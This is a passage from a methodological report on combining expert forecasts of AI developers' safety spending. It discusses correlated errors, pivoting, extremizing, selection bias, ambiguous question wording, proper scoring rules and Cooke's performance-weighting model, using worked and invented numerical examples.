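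| Correlation of errors | 5 experts | 50 experts | 339 experts | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 50 | 339 | None |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 8.5 | 9.7 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, described such upper limits as "remarkably low".

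The correlation between experts' errors varies from panel to panel. Kallen and Cooke (2002), in *Expert Aggregation with Dependence*, studied 28 panels whose members had also answered questions with known answers. They measured how often the experts' medians fell on the same side of the truth. The average correlation was about 0.55 among eight experts on how pollutants from a nuclear accident disperse, and 0.32 among five investment managers who forecast office rents in Dutch cities. In about half of the panels, the data ruled out independence. The other panels mostly had fewer test questions, so dependence would have been harder to detect.

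These correlations reflect only whether each forecast was too high or too low. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, a correlation of 0.32 in direction corresponds to about 0.48 in the errors themselves, so even the investment managers' errors probably had a correlation close to the 0.5 in the example.

A panel on safety spending could easily do as badly. Nearly everyone who forecasts Anthropic's safety share will start from its figure of 6 percent for one week in July 2026. Suppose this starting point is typically off by 3 percentage points for the year being forecast, and each expert's own adjustments add an independent error of about 3 points. The correlation between any two experts' errors is then 0.5. One expert's typical error is 4.2 points. Averaging 50 experts reduces it to about 3.0 points, and adding more experts cannot bring it below 3.

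The spread of the answers would hide the problem. These 50 forecasts would differ from one another by about 3 points, so an organiser who assumed they were independent would calculate the standard error of their average as 3/√50, or 0.4 points, when the true figure is seven times as large.

Organisers can at least stop experts from copying one another. Da and Huang (2019) ran experiments on Estimize, a website where users forecast company earnings, that restricted what randomly selected users could see. They report in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* that independent forecasts produced a more accurate consensus, and the site switched to a "blind" format in November 2015. A private first round, as in Delphi and IDEA, also prevents copying, but it can't remove the influence of the July figure, which every expert has already read. Withholding such figures from a briefing pack would be a poor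 remedy, because they are some of the best evidence available.

### Asking experts what the others will say

In *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared* (2019), Palley and Soll proposed a way to estimate how much of an average comes from shared information. Their method, pivoting, asks each expert for their own forecast and for a guess at the average of everyone else's. They report that it can significantly outperform the simple average.

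An expert who knows only the public figures should give the same number for their own forecast and for their guess at what the others will forecast. An expert with private information that suggests higher spending should raise their own forecast by more than their guess, since many of the others won't have seen that information. If the panel's average forecast is higher than its average guess, the private information probably suggests higher spending, and the organiser should raise the combined forecast.

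Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, sets out the model behind this. Let *s* be the value that the shared information suggests, *y* the outcome, and *k* the weight that the average forecast gives to private information. In a large panel whose private information is right on average:

average forecast = s + k(y − s)

average guess about the others = s + k²(y − s)

The gap between the two is *k*(1 − *k*)(*y* − *s*), and the average forecast still misses the outcome by (1 − *k*)(*y* − *s*). Adding the gap divided by *k* would correct the forecast exactly, but the organiser doesn't know *k*, and a guess that is too low could push the forecast far past the outcome. The minimal pivot cautiously adds the gap once, and the neutral pivot adds it twice. Adding the gap *m* times leaves a fraction 1 − *mk* of the original error. Since *k* is between 0 and 1, two is the largest multiple that can never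 make the error bigger, which is why Rilling recommends the neutral pivot.

For example, suppose the safety share estimated from public figures is 6 percent, the outcome will be 10 percent, and *k* is 0.4. The average forecast is then 7.6 percent, and the average guess about the others' forecasts is 6.64 percent. The minimal pivot adds the difference of 0.96 percentage points to the average forecast, giving 8.56 percent. The neutral pivot adds it twice, giving 9.52 percent.

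Rilling tested the neutral pivot on data from twelve experiments in which people judged things like calories in pictured meals, biased coins and basketball games. The method beat the simple average in all twelve and had the lowest error of seven methods in eight. For grocery prices, it reduced the typical error by about an eighth, from 8.90 to 7.79. In nine of the experiments, the estimated ideal number of times to add the gap was above two, so even this larger correction was usually too small.

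Those crowds had at least 46 members, and in the three coin experiments the researchers supplied private evidence by showing people extra flips that not everyone saw. Experts forecasting safety spending may have much less private evidence. Only 6 percent of LEAP's experts work at the five leading AI companies it lists. If they alone had private information, *k* would be at most 0.06, and the neutral pivot would remove at most 12 percent of the error. Palley and Soll also found that the minimal pivot helped less when a coin's true chance of heads was close to 0 or 100 percent, and safety shares are usually close to zero.

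Pivoting can make a small panel's forecast much less accurate. The five invented experts from the previous section averaged 9.8 percent because one of them said 30. If their average guess about the others was 7 percent, the neutral pivot would give 3 × 9.8 − 2 × 7 = 15.4 percent. That would be an improvement if the high forecast came from inside knowledge. But if that expert had counted ordinary product training as safety work and the outcome was 6 percent, pivoting would increase the error from 3.8 to 9.4 percentage points.

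A related method works for questions with a few fixed answers. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) ask people to give their own answer and predict what percentage of others will give each answer. The organiser then picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted.

The main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because it is a large, famous city, and they expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg say no and expect to be in the minority. Suppose 60 percent of people would say yes if Philadelphia were not the capital, and 90 percent would if it were. People who know these rates but are unsure of the answer will predict a yes vote between 60 and 90 percent. The actual yes vote is 60 percent, so "no" gets more votes than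 predicted and the method selects it.

Across 490 questions, this method made 21.3 percent fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48 percent for state capitals but only 14 percent for general knowledge. Prelec and colleagues also asked art professionals to put artworks into price bands. For a $100,000 work, the average professional had a 30 percent chance of correctly pricing it above $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10 percent of the time. Each professional had sensibly taken into account that most art is cheap, and combining their votes counted that fact repeatedly. A panel that knows most companies spend little on safety could overlook one that spends unusually heavily in the same way.

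The surprisingly popular method needs no verified outcome, so it suits figures that developers keep secret. An organiser could ask whether a developer put at least 10 percent of its R&D compute into safety last year. If 70 percent of the panel said yes, perhaps remembering OpenAI's 20 percent pledge, but the panel had predicted that 85 percent would, the method's answer would be no. But the method can only draw on what somebody on the panel knows. If nobody knows more than the press has reported, its answer is at best a sound reading of the press coverage. It also assumes honest answers, and people who want a particular result could submit false predictions of the vote.

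### Averages that are too cautious

Averaged probabilities tend to be underconfident when experts have different evidence. Suppose two experts begin at 50 percent on whether a developer will reach a 10 percent safety share. One learns about its hiring plans, the other learns about its allocation of chips, and each moves to 70 percent. That change multiplies each expert's odds by 7/3. If the two pieces of evidence are independent given the outcome, the combined odds are 7/3 × 7/3 = 49/9, a probability of about 84 percent, whereas the average of the two forecasts is 70 percent.

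Ranjan and Gneiting proved in 2010 that any weighted average of differing forecasts is underconfident if each forecaster is well calibrated, meaning that events they call 70 percent likely happen 70 percent of the time. For example, suppose one forecaster always gives the base rate of 50 percent, and another always knows the answer and says 0 or 100 percent. Both are well calibrated. Their average is 25 or 75 percent, but the event never happens when the average is 25 percent and always happens when it is 75 percent.

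In *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, Satopää and Ungar (2015) extended the proof to amounts, so it also covers forecasts of a safety share. They argue that medians have a similar weakness, because any rule that picks a value from the middle of the forecasts reduces measurement error without adding up the forecasters' evidence.

Extremizing tries to correct the underconfidence by moving the average further from the middle. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, use this formula for an averaged probability *p*:

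extremized probability = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

This multiplies the log-odds by *a*. Setting *a* = 1 changes nothing, and setting *a* = 2 raises 70 percent to 84 percent, which is the right answer for the two experts above.

Baron and colleagues give two explanations for why extremizing often helps. First, random errors are lopsided near the ends of the scale. Someone who ought to say 90 percent can be at most 10 points too high but up to 90 points too low, which pulls the mean towards 50 percent but not the median. Second, careful forecasters give less extreme probabilities because they know they are missing information, which pulls both the mean and the median towards 50 percent. Other panel members may have that information, so the group's forecast should be more confident than its typical member's.

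They then looked for the best value of *a* using 80 questions from a large forecasting tournament. Each question was about an event such as an election and had two possible answers. The table reports Brier scores, which are based on squared errors, so lower is better.

| Forecasters | Method | Best *a* | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts | Mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
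| Self-rated experts | Median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Others | Mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Others | Median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

The pattern fits both explanations. The median needed less extremizing than the mean, and the experts, who presumably felt they were missing less information, needed less than the others. The improvements look a little better than they would on new questions because Baron and colleagues chose each *a* to give the best score on the same questions. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) developed a version with one adjustable parameter and applied it to forecasts from over 1,300 experts. By 2018 such methods were a standard benchmark in forecasting competitions, according to *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017).

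Critics object to the discretion that extremizing gives the organiser. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) calls the usual techniques ad hoc because they start from an average that rests on an unrealistic model and then correct the resulting bias. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* points out that the organiser has to choose the size of the adjustment. Tournament organisers can use past questions to choose it, but no one has a set of resolved questions about safety spending.

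Extremizing makes the forecast worse when the experts share their evidence. If both experts had reached 70 percent by reading the same article, 70 percent would be the right forecast, and raising it to 84 would increase the expected squared error from 0.21 to 0.23. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* illustrates this with a coin whose chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 100 percent. An expert who sees one flip land heads should put the chance of heads on the next flip at two-thirds. Two-thirds is also the right combined forecast if two experts saw the same flip, but the combined forecast should be higher if they saw different flips land heads.

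The exact figure for two different flips is 75 percent. Multiplying the odds, as in the hiring and chips example, would give 80 percent. That is too high because both flips are evidence about the same unknown, the coin's bias. Experts on safety spending are often in this position. Two of them might talk to different employees and still learn about the same thing, the chief executive's attitude to safety.

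Sometimes the average is already too extreme. Baron and colleagues found other data in which the best *a* was below 1, meaning that the organiser should have moved the average towards 50 percent. Presumably the forecasters had been much too confident.

The adjustment can also go in the wrong direction. Satopää and Ungar show that an organiser should move the average away from the base rate, which need not be 50 percent. If it rains on 20 percent of days, an average forecast of 30 percent means the forecasters have seen signs of rain, so the organiser should raise the average even though it is below 50 percent.

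The point from which forecasts are extremized matters a great deal for a question about a high safety threshold. Suppose developers reach a 10 percent safety share in only 5 percent of cases, and a panel's average probability that one developer will reach it is 20 percent. Extremizing away from 50 percent with *a* = 2 lowers the forecast to 6 percent. Extremizing away from the base rate by the same factor raises it to 54 percent. Nobody knows the real base rate, because so few safety shares are public, so an organiser who extremizes may not know whether to raise or lower the average. Since forecasters also share much of their evidence, the best default for safety spending is to leave the average alone.

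### Slow updating

A panel that gives forecasts every month can also respond to news too slowly. Economists test for this by checking whether changes in the average forecast predict its later errors:

outcome − average forecast = α + β × (average forecast − previous average forecast) + noise

Both forecasts have to be for the same date. If the average already reflected all the news, its latest change would not predict its remaining error, and β would be zero. A positive β means that an average that has just risen is usually still too low.

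In *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process* (2015), Coibion and Gorodnichenko ran this regression on professional forecasts of US inflation and found a β of about 1.2. When the average forecast rose by 1 percentage point, inflation turned out, on average, about 1.2 points higher than the revised forecast. In a simple model where forecasters mix new information with their old forecast, the weight on the new information is 1/(1 + β), or about 45 percent.

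In *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020) compared each forecaster's errors with that person's own revisions. They found a negative relationship for most economic variables, meaning that someone who had just raised a forecast had usually raised it too far. The average of the same people's forecasts nevertheless typically moved too little.

The two findings are compatible because forecasters see different information. Suppose a developer's safety share is about to rise from 5 to 10 percent, and each expert hears a different rumour that is right on average but very unreliable. Each expert should move 30 percent of the way towards the rumour but moves 50 percent, so they overreact individually, and those who heard the most extreme rumours overshoot the most. Averaging the forecasts cancels out the errors in the rumours and leaves a much more reliable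 signal, so the average forecast should rise nearly all the way to 10 percent, but it rises only to 7.5 percent. On these numbers, β is −0.4 for individuals and +1 for the average.

A panel can correct for slow updating by adding β times the latest change in its average forecast to that forecast. If the average forecast of a developer's 2027 share has risen from 6 to 7 percent, a β of 1.2 gives a corrected forecast of 8.2 percent. Applying this β, which comes from inflation forecasts, to safety spending would be rash because Coibion and Gorodnichenko could compare decades of inflation forecasts with published outcomes, and no such record exists for safety spending.

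Even the sign of β is uncertain. Averaging turns individual overreaction into group underreaction only when people react to different news. News about safety spending mostly arrives in announcements that everyone reads on the same day, such as the September 2026 report that OpenAI had moved compute to safety work. If every expert overreacts to an announcement, so does the average, and adding more of the latest change to the forecast would make it worse.

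Some of the slowness arises because people don't revisit their answers. If 40 percent of a panel leave an old forecast in place and the rest update correctly, β is 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. The organiser can reduce this part of the slowness, without estimating anything, by sending blank forms and recording who has reconsidered. The average should also cover the same people each time, since a change in who answered can look like a change of mind.

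### Who accepts the invitation

The organiser's choice of experts can affect the result more than any formula for combining their forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* illustrates this. The project brought together 22 people with opposing views on the danger from AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy and others in the effective altruism movement had suggested the 11 "concerned" participants, who were specialists. Nine of the 11 "skeptics" were superforecasters.

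The median concerned participant started with a 25 percent chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median skeptic with 0.1 percent. The participants spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking, and each side learned to summarise the other's arguments well. At the end the medians were 20 and 0.12 percent. A linear pool of forecasts at those two medians would give about 16 percent if four-fifths came from concerned participants, and about 4 percent if four-fifths came from skeptics.

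The institute recruited these people because they disagreed, so the gap between them is wider than it would be on an ordinary panel. They were also asked about catastrophe, not budgets. On LEAP's early questions, different kinds of experts gave much the same answers. But an organiser of a panel on safety spending can't assume similar agreement, because each kind of expert would know quite different things about it.

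Safety researchers know what their work costs and how hard it can be to get compute. They may also think first of alignment research, which would lower their estimates, and researchers who left a company in frustration may forecast lower still. Company staff can see more of the real allocation, but they may take their employer's public commitments at face value. Generalists such as superforecasters are more likely to start from how often companies keep such promises. They also depend most on the public figures, so their errors may be the most correlated. These are guesses, since no one has published a comparison of these groups.

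Who says yes matters as well as whom the organiser asks. For an average, the effect of refusals is:

bias = share who refuse × (average of those who accept − average of those who refuse)

Suppose an organiser invites 43 people and nine accept, as happened to Murray and colleagues. If those nine averaged 8 percent and the other 34 would have averaged 4 percent, the result would be 3.2 percentage points higher than the average of all 43. Inviting ten times as many people would leave this bias the same if the same kinds of people accepted.

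Confidentiality makes the problem worse for safety spending. Employees who know next year's compute plan have the most to lose by discussing it, so the people who agree to take part may be the least informed. An organiser could offer anonymity, but a forecast from someone with inside knowledge might still reveal a secret, and a careful employer would forbid staff from giving one.

Pollsters reweight uneven samples, and a panel can do the same. In this invented example, the three groups keep the same opinions and only their weights change.

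| Weights | Safety researchers (average 4%) | Company staff (average 9%) | Generalists (average 6%) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruited through safety groups | 60% | 10% | 30% | 5.1% |
| Recruited through companies | 20% | 50% | 30% | 7.1% |
| Equal weights | 33% | 33% | 33% | 6.3% |

Fixing the weights before anyone answers stops the organiser from choosing them to get a convenient result, and publishing each group's average lets readers apply their own. Reweighting can't recover the views of the people within each group who refused to answer. It is also meant to make a panel representative, which suits a pollster who wants to know what a population thinks. A forecaster wants to know what developers spend on safety, and the experts on even a perfectly representative panel could all be wrong about that.

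### Experts who answer different questions

An average can also combine answers to different questions without anyone noticing. The invented developer with costs of $10 billion has a safety share of 1.5 percent under the narrow definition, 4 percent under the middle one and 7 percent under the broad one. If 50 experts all knew its accounts perfectly but the question didn't define "safety", 20 might use the narrow definition, 20 the middle one and 10 the broad one. Their average would be 3.6 percent, which isn't correct under any of the three.

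The experts would appear to disagree about the company even though they do not. The panel's average could also change without any change in what they believed about spending. If a widely reported theft of a model led ten experts to switch from the narrow definition to the broad one, the average would rise from 3.6 to 4.7 percent.

LEAP's question about slow, moderate and rapid AI progress shows how this can happen even to a careful organiser. Titotal distinguishes three questions that look alike:

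- What is the probability that progress will be rapid?
- What is the probability that "rapid" will be the LEAP panel's most common choice in 2030?
- What percentage of LEAP panelists will choose "rapid" in 2030?

The survey asked for the percentage of panelists. A footnote in the report described the question about the panel's most common choice. The main text presented the result as a plain probability, stating that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of the rapid scenario.

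The same belief can produce different answers to these questions. An expert might actually think rapid progress is 23 percent likely. Titotal supposes that this expert gives the panel a 90 percent chance of choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid, and a 20 percent chance of choosing it by mistake if progress is not rapid. The expert's probability that the panel chooses "rapid" is then 0.23 × 90 + 0.77 × 20, or about 36 percent.

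The best answer for the percentage of panelists depends on the scoring. If 85 percent of the panel would choose "rapid" in a rapid world and 20 percent otherwise, an expert should answer 35 percent to minimise squared error, which LEAP used, but 20 percent to minimise absolute error. Few people would work this out during a long survey. The question and its scenarios ran to three and a half pages, and one superforecaster on the panel admitted answering the wrong question. Because no one knows how many others did too, the 23 percent has no clear meaning.

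The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the three passages that used the figure. The report now states that the average expert thinks 23 percent of LEAP panelists will say the world most closely matches the rapid scenario. The institute also defended the question, saying it wanted to score its experts' accuracy. People may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but anyone can count the panel's votes. Ezra Karger, one of LEAP's researchers, added that asking about the group helps when an expert is stubborn, because someone who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still predict fairly what the others will say.

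Titotal accepted that the rest of the report stood, since the problem affected only one of 18 questions, but did not accept that the wording separates an expert's own view from the group's. An expert could answer 50 percent because they expect the panel to judge well and think rapid progress is as likely as not, or because they think the panelists will choose at random. Titotal would ask for the plain probability first and add separate questions about the panel for scoring.

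The institute reasonably wanted a question it could score, but titotal's solution is better and also applies to safety spending. An organiser who can't expect a developer to publish its safety share might ask what the panel will estimate in 2029. That would be a reasonable extra question, but reporting the answer as a forecast of spending would repeat LEAP's mistake.

When experts define safety spending differently, the organiser can ask each of them to estimate the seven activities separately, then add up the ones that each definition includes. Experts must then answer seven questions instead of one, and many will have little idea what a developer spends on an activity such as monitoring. They may also overestimate small items just because the form lists them.

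An easier option is a test question. The organiser could show the panel the invented developer's accounts and ask for its safety share under the survey's definition. Anyone who answers 7 percent when the correct answer is 4 percent has counted security and policy staff, and can correct the mistake before making a forecast. Explaining the definition again to people who fail is better than dropping them, because dropping them would change who is on the panel.

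## Scoring and weighting forecasters when the outcome is hidden

Well-informed experts should get more weight than poorly informed ones, but an organiser can only tell them apart by scoring their forecasts. Scoring is straightforward when the outcome becomes public, but much harder when a developer keeps its safety spending secret.

### Scores that reward honesty

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters expect their best score from reporting what they believe. For a yes-or-no event, the usual choice is the Brier score, where *f* is the reported probability and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

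Brier score = (f − y)²

Lower scores are better. Suppose an expert believes there is a 30 percent chance that a developer will reach a 10 percent safety share. The expected scores for an honest report of 30 percent and an exaggerated report of 10 percent are:

honest: 0.3 × (0.3 − 1)² + 0.7 × (0.3 − 0)² = 0.21

exaggerated: 0.3 × (0.1 − 1)² + 0.7 × (0.1 − 0)² = 0.25

In general, moving a report away from the expert's true belief by *d* adds *d*² to the expected score. Other reasonable-looking scores lack this property. If the organiser used the plain distance between *f* and *y*, the expert would expect a score of 0.42 from reporting honestly but only 0.30 from reporting zero.

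For amounts, LEAP and similar panels ask for percentiles, and the proper score for those is the quantile score, or pinball score. If *q* is the expert's value at probability level *p*, and *y* is now the amount that occurs:

pinball score = p(y − q) if y is at least q, and (1 − p)(q − y) if y is below q

Suppose an expert thinks every safety share from 2 to 10 percent is equally likely, so the 75th percentile is 8 percent. Reporting 8 gives an expected score of 0.75, and reporting either 6 or 10 gives 1.0, where lower is better. For a 75th-percentile forecast, each percentage point of underestimation adds 0.75 to the score and each point of overestimation adds 0.25. Raising the report therefore lowers the expected score only while the outcome has more than a 25 percent chance of being higher.

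### Why forecasters might not be honest

Proper scores stop rewarding honesty when only the best forecaster wins a prize. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, describe two forecasters, one who thinks an event is 80 percent likely and one who thinks it is 90 percent likely. If both are honest, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she considers 20 percent likely. If she reports 95 percent instead, she wins if the event happens, so her chance of the prize rises to 80 percent. Her expected Brier score gets slightly worse, from 0.16 to 0.18, but the prize depends only on rank.

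At least one contest winner has said he did something similar. Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 competition to predict college basketball results, explained that he had modelled both the games and his rivals' likely entries, then searched for the submission most likely to finish in the top five. Forecasters often earn the title of superforecaster by rank, too.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no competition can always make honesty the single best strategy unless it involves chance. They propose a lottery in which a better score gives a forecaster a better chance of winning. With two forecasters, each one's chance is 50 percent plus half the amount by which their Brier score is lower than the other's. If the event in the example doesn't happen, the honest forecasts score 0.64 and 0.81, so the first forecaster wins with a probability of 58.5 percent. Honesty is now the best strategy, but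 the worse forecaster often wins. Holding a separate lottery for each of many independent events would almost always reward the best forecaster, but a panel on safety spending would have only a few, closely related questions.

Exaggeration doesn't necessarily make the aggregate less accurate. Witkowski and colleagues cite a 2013 finding that, in one widely used model, the simple average of strategically exaggerated forecasts is more accurate than the average of honest ones, probably because exaggeration offsets the underconfidence of averages. Exaggerated forecasts are still a poor basis for deciding which experts to trust.

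Concern for reputation may also distort forecasts, though we can only guess how strongly it would affect a panel on safety spending. Some experts may stay close to their colleagues' forecasts because being wrong alone is more embarrassing than being wrong with everyone else. A little-known expert may prefer a bold number that would attract attention if it proved right. Making forecasts anonymous reduces both temptations but also removes some of the reward for accuracy.

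Experts can also shade their forecasts to influence policy. A low forecast of safety spending supports the case for a legal minimum, and a high one supports the case for letting companies regulate themselves. A proper score does little to prevent this. If a panel deducted $100 times the Brier score from each expert's fee, shading a probability by 20 percentage points would cost an expert $4 on average, which a committed campaigner would gladly pay. Using the median limits how far one campaigner can move the aggregate.

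Employees of a developer may have private knowledge, a financial stake in the answer and a duty of confidentiality. Suppose an employee knows that her company plans a safety share of 3 percent, while the public expects 6 percent. Reporting 3 percent could get her fired, and if she owns shares, the bad publicity could also lose her money. Repeating the public figure is safest for her, but the organiser would mistake it for independent support. Staff can help more safely by checking whether a question's definitions make sense. If they do forecast, the organiser should ask every panelist to declare employers, shareholdings and campaign roles, and publish the aggregate with and without the forecasts of those who have a stake.

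### Cooke's classical model

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the best-known method for weighting experts by performance. In his classical model, experts answer the questions of interest and also calibration questions, whose answers the experts don't know but the organiser already knows or will soon learn. Each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for every question. If an expert is well calibrated, then over many questions 5 percent of the true answers should fall below the expert's 5th percentile, 45 percent between the 5th and 50th, 45 percent between the 50th and 95th, and 5 percent above the 95th.

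The calibration score measures how well an expert's record fits this pattern. If *sᵢ* is the fraction of the *N* true answers that fell in interval *i*, and *pᵢ* is the fraction expected there, Cooke, in *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*, calculates:

D = 2N × the sum of sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ) over the four intervals

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a *D* at least this large by chance. With enough questions, *D* approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The table uses this approximation for two invented experts who answered ten questions.

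| Where the true answer fell | Expected number | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5th percentile | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| 5th to 50th percentile | 4.5 | 4 | 2 |
| 50th to 95th percentile | 4.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Above the 95th percentile | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| *D* | | 0.9 | 15.0 |
| Calibration score | | 0.83 | 0.002 |

The information score measures how concentrated an expert's distributions are, compared with one spread evenly over a range that covers everybody's answers. According to Cooke, doubling this score corresponds roughly to halving the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles. An expert's weight in the linear pool is proportional to:

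calibration score × information score, or zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off

The organiser chooses the cut-off that gives the combined forecast the best score on the calibration questions. Calibration largely determines the weights. Even if expert B had twice expert A's information score, A would get more than 99 percent of the weight.

Cooke doesn't simply add up Brier scores, because the total can't always distinguish a well-calibrated expert from a badly calibrated one. Someone who gives heads a 50 percent chance on each of 100 coin tosses gets the same total whether 50 or all 100 land heads. *Convolution of Scale Invariant Continuous Ranked Probability Scores* (2023) argues more generally that scores designed for single questions are usually unsuitable for evaluating or combining experts.

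### Do performance weights beat equal weights?

Testing performance weights on the same questions used to set them works in their favor. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) found that they outperformed equal weights in 32 of 33 studies on this test. A fairer test is to set the weights with 80 percent of the calibration questions and score the combined forecast on the rest. Performance weights outperformed equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies on that test. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended it to 49 studies with 530 experts, and performance weights did better in 42.

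Performance weighting had the advantage because its forecasts were narrower, not because they were better calibrated. On the held-out questions, the average calibration score was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.5, so the loss in calibration is small.

Performance weights also improved single-number predictions. Pooling the experts' whole distributions with these weights and then taking the median cut the typical error by 39 percent compared with averaging the experts' medians. Cooke and colleagues report a 65 percent reduction, but they found that the averaged medians had a typical error 1.65 times as large, which is a different measure. Most of the improvement came from pooling the distributions. Doing so with equal weights cut the error by 32 percent, and performance weights removed about 12 percent of what remained.

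In one of their examples, experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of 48 experts' medians was 533, but the median of their pooled distributions was close to 200. A panel on safety spending can get the benefit of pooling without asking any calibration questions.

Hanea, Burgman and colleagues report in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements* that critics argue stable differences between experts are too hard to measure. Cooke and colleagues tested this by shuffling the answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times. If the differences were only luck, the real panel's average calibration score should exceed 95 percent of the shuffled ones in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. They estimate that luck might explain the differences in about a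 fifth of the panels.

Earlier tests were less favourable. In the first, Robert Clemen left out one calibration question at a time, and performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies but none when they expanded the set to 40. Colson and Cooke reply that leaving out one question biases the test against performance weights. Suppose one expert gives heads an 80 percent chance on every toss, another gives it 20 percent, and half of the tosses land heads. If each expert's weight is proportional to the probability they gave the actual results, both get equal weight, and the pooled chance of heads is 50 percent. Leaving out one of the tails makes the first expert's record look four times as good as the second's, so the pool gives heads 68 percent and the missing tail only 32 percent.

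The objection is sound, but other problems remain. Much of the favourable evidence comes from Cooke and his collaborators, and the main test uses the same calibration and information scores that determine the weights. Performance weights did worse in some studies, including one on surgical procedures in San Diego, where they lost no matter how many questions the researchers used to set them. The weights can also be unstable. In a study of melting ice sheets, the weights of seven of the 20 experts varied between zero and 100 percent depending on which 13 of the 16 calibration questions were used.

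Independent comparisons give Cooke's model qualified support. *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) reanalysed 45 older studies using a different score and a new Bayesian method. The new method had a 0.999 probability of beating equal weights, but only a 0.66 probability of beating Cooke's model. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) ran simulations with eight experts and 20 calibration questions. Weights without an optimised cut-off reduced the pinball score on new questions by 13 to 19 percent compared with equal weights. With the cut-off, nearly all the weight went to one or two experts, and the gain mostly disappeared.

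A panel on safety spending should therefore start with equal weights and also publish a version that uses performance weights with no cut-off. Giving nearly all the weight to one person would be especially risky here, because that person's definition of safety would become the panel's.

### Calibration questions for safety spending

Good calibration questions test the skills that the real question requires. The studies that Cooke and colleagues collected each used between 7 and 21 calibration questions. The table lists possible questions for this subject.

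| Calibration question | Source of the answer | Skill tested |
|---|---|---|
| What R&D expense will Anthropic report for next quarter? | Company accounts | Estimating a developer's total budget |
| What share of OpenAI's job advertisements on a given day are for safety work? | The organiser's unpublished count | Judging safety's share of hiring |
| How many people will sign Google DeepMind's safety papers this year? | The organiser's count under fixed rules | Estimating safety staff |
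| How much will the UK's AI Security Institute spend next year? | Government accounts | Costing safety work |
| What will valuation per employee be at the leading AI companies? | Market and company data | Forecasting fast-growing quantities |

The last question resembles one from LEAP's fourth wave. The Forecasting Research Institute gave panelists a baseline of $14.2 million per employee, and the median expert expected $20 million by the end of 2030. A version used for calibration would need to resolve much sooner.

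The calibration questions should cover several companies, because if all ten concerned Anthropic's accounts, one surprising quarter could make every expert look overconfident. An expert who forecasts published accounts well may still know nothing about how managers divide compute inside the company. Cooke's tests mostly compare experts' performance on one set of calibration questions with their performance on another, so they offer much weaker evidence about skill at forecasting figures that nobody can see.

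### When the company chooses the definition

Waiting for the company to announce a figure is the simplest way to resolve a question about hidden spending, but a company that chooses its own definition can also choose which forecasters score best. The invented developer's safety share is 1.5, 4 or 7 percent of costs, depending on the definition. Suppose three forecasters gave medians of 2, 4 and 8 percent. The table shows their pinball scores, each of which is half the distance between the forecaster's median and the announced figure.

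| Announced figure | Forecast of 2% | Forecast of 4% | Forecast of 8% | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% (narrow) | 0.25 | 1.25 | 3.25 | 2% |
| 4% (middle) | 1.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 4% |
| 7% (broad) | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 8% |

The company can make any of the three win without stating a false number or changing its spending. If the organiser then gives the winner more weight, the announcement also shifts the panel's next forecast. Forecasters who expect this will predict the announcement rather than the actual spending. An expert who is sure of the middle figure but expects the company to use the broad definition should answer 7 percent, and a proper scoring rule will reward that answer.

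Fixing the definition beforehand prevents this, but the company can still choose not to publish. Suppose an expert thinks shares of 4 and 8 percent are equally likely, and expects the company to publish only the higher figure. If the question is void when the company publishes nothing, as in the sample question about Anthropic's 2027 share, the expert is scored only when the share is 8 percent, so the best answer is 8 percent even though the expected share is 6. The organiser should ask separately how likely the company is to publish each possible share, and describe the main forecast as the share if the company publishes it.

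### Councils, proxies and auditors

A resolution council is a group of judges who agree to estimate the outcome when the forecasts come due. Random errors by the council add noise to the scores but don't favour any forecaster. Suppose the true share is 6 percent, two experts forecast 5 and 8 percent, and the council's errors average zero with a standard deviation of 3 points. The experts' expected squared errors are 1 + 9 = 10 and 4 + 9 = 13, so the better forecaster still scores better on average. If the council's estimates instead centre on 8 percent with the same spread, perhaps because the judges rely on company statements, the expected squared errors become 18 and 9, and the worse forecaster scores better on average.

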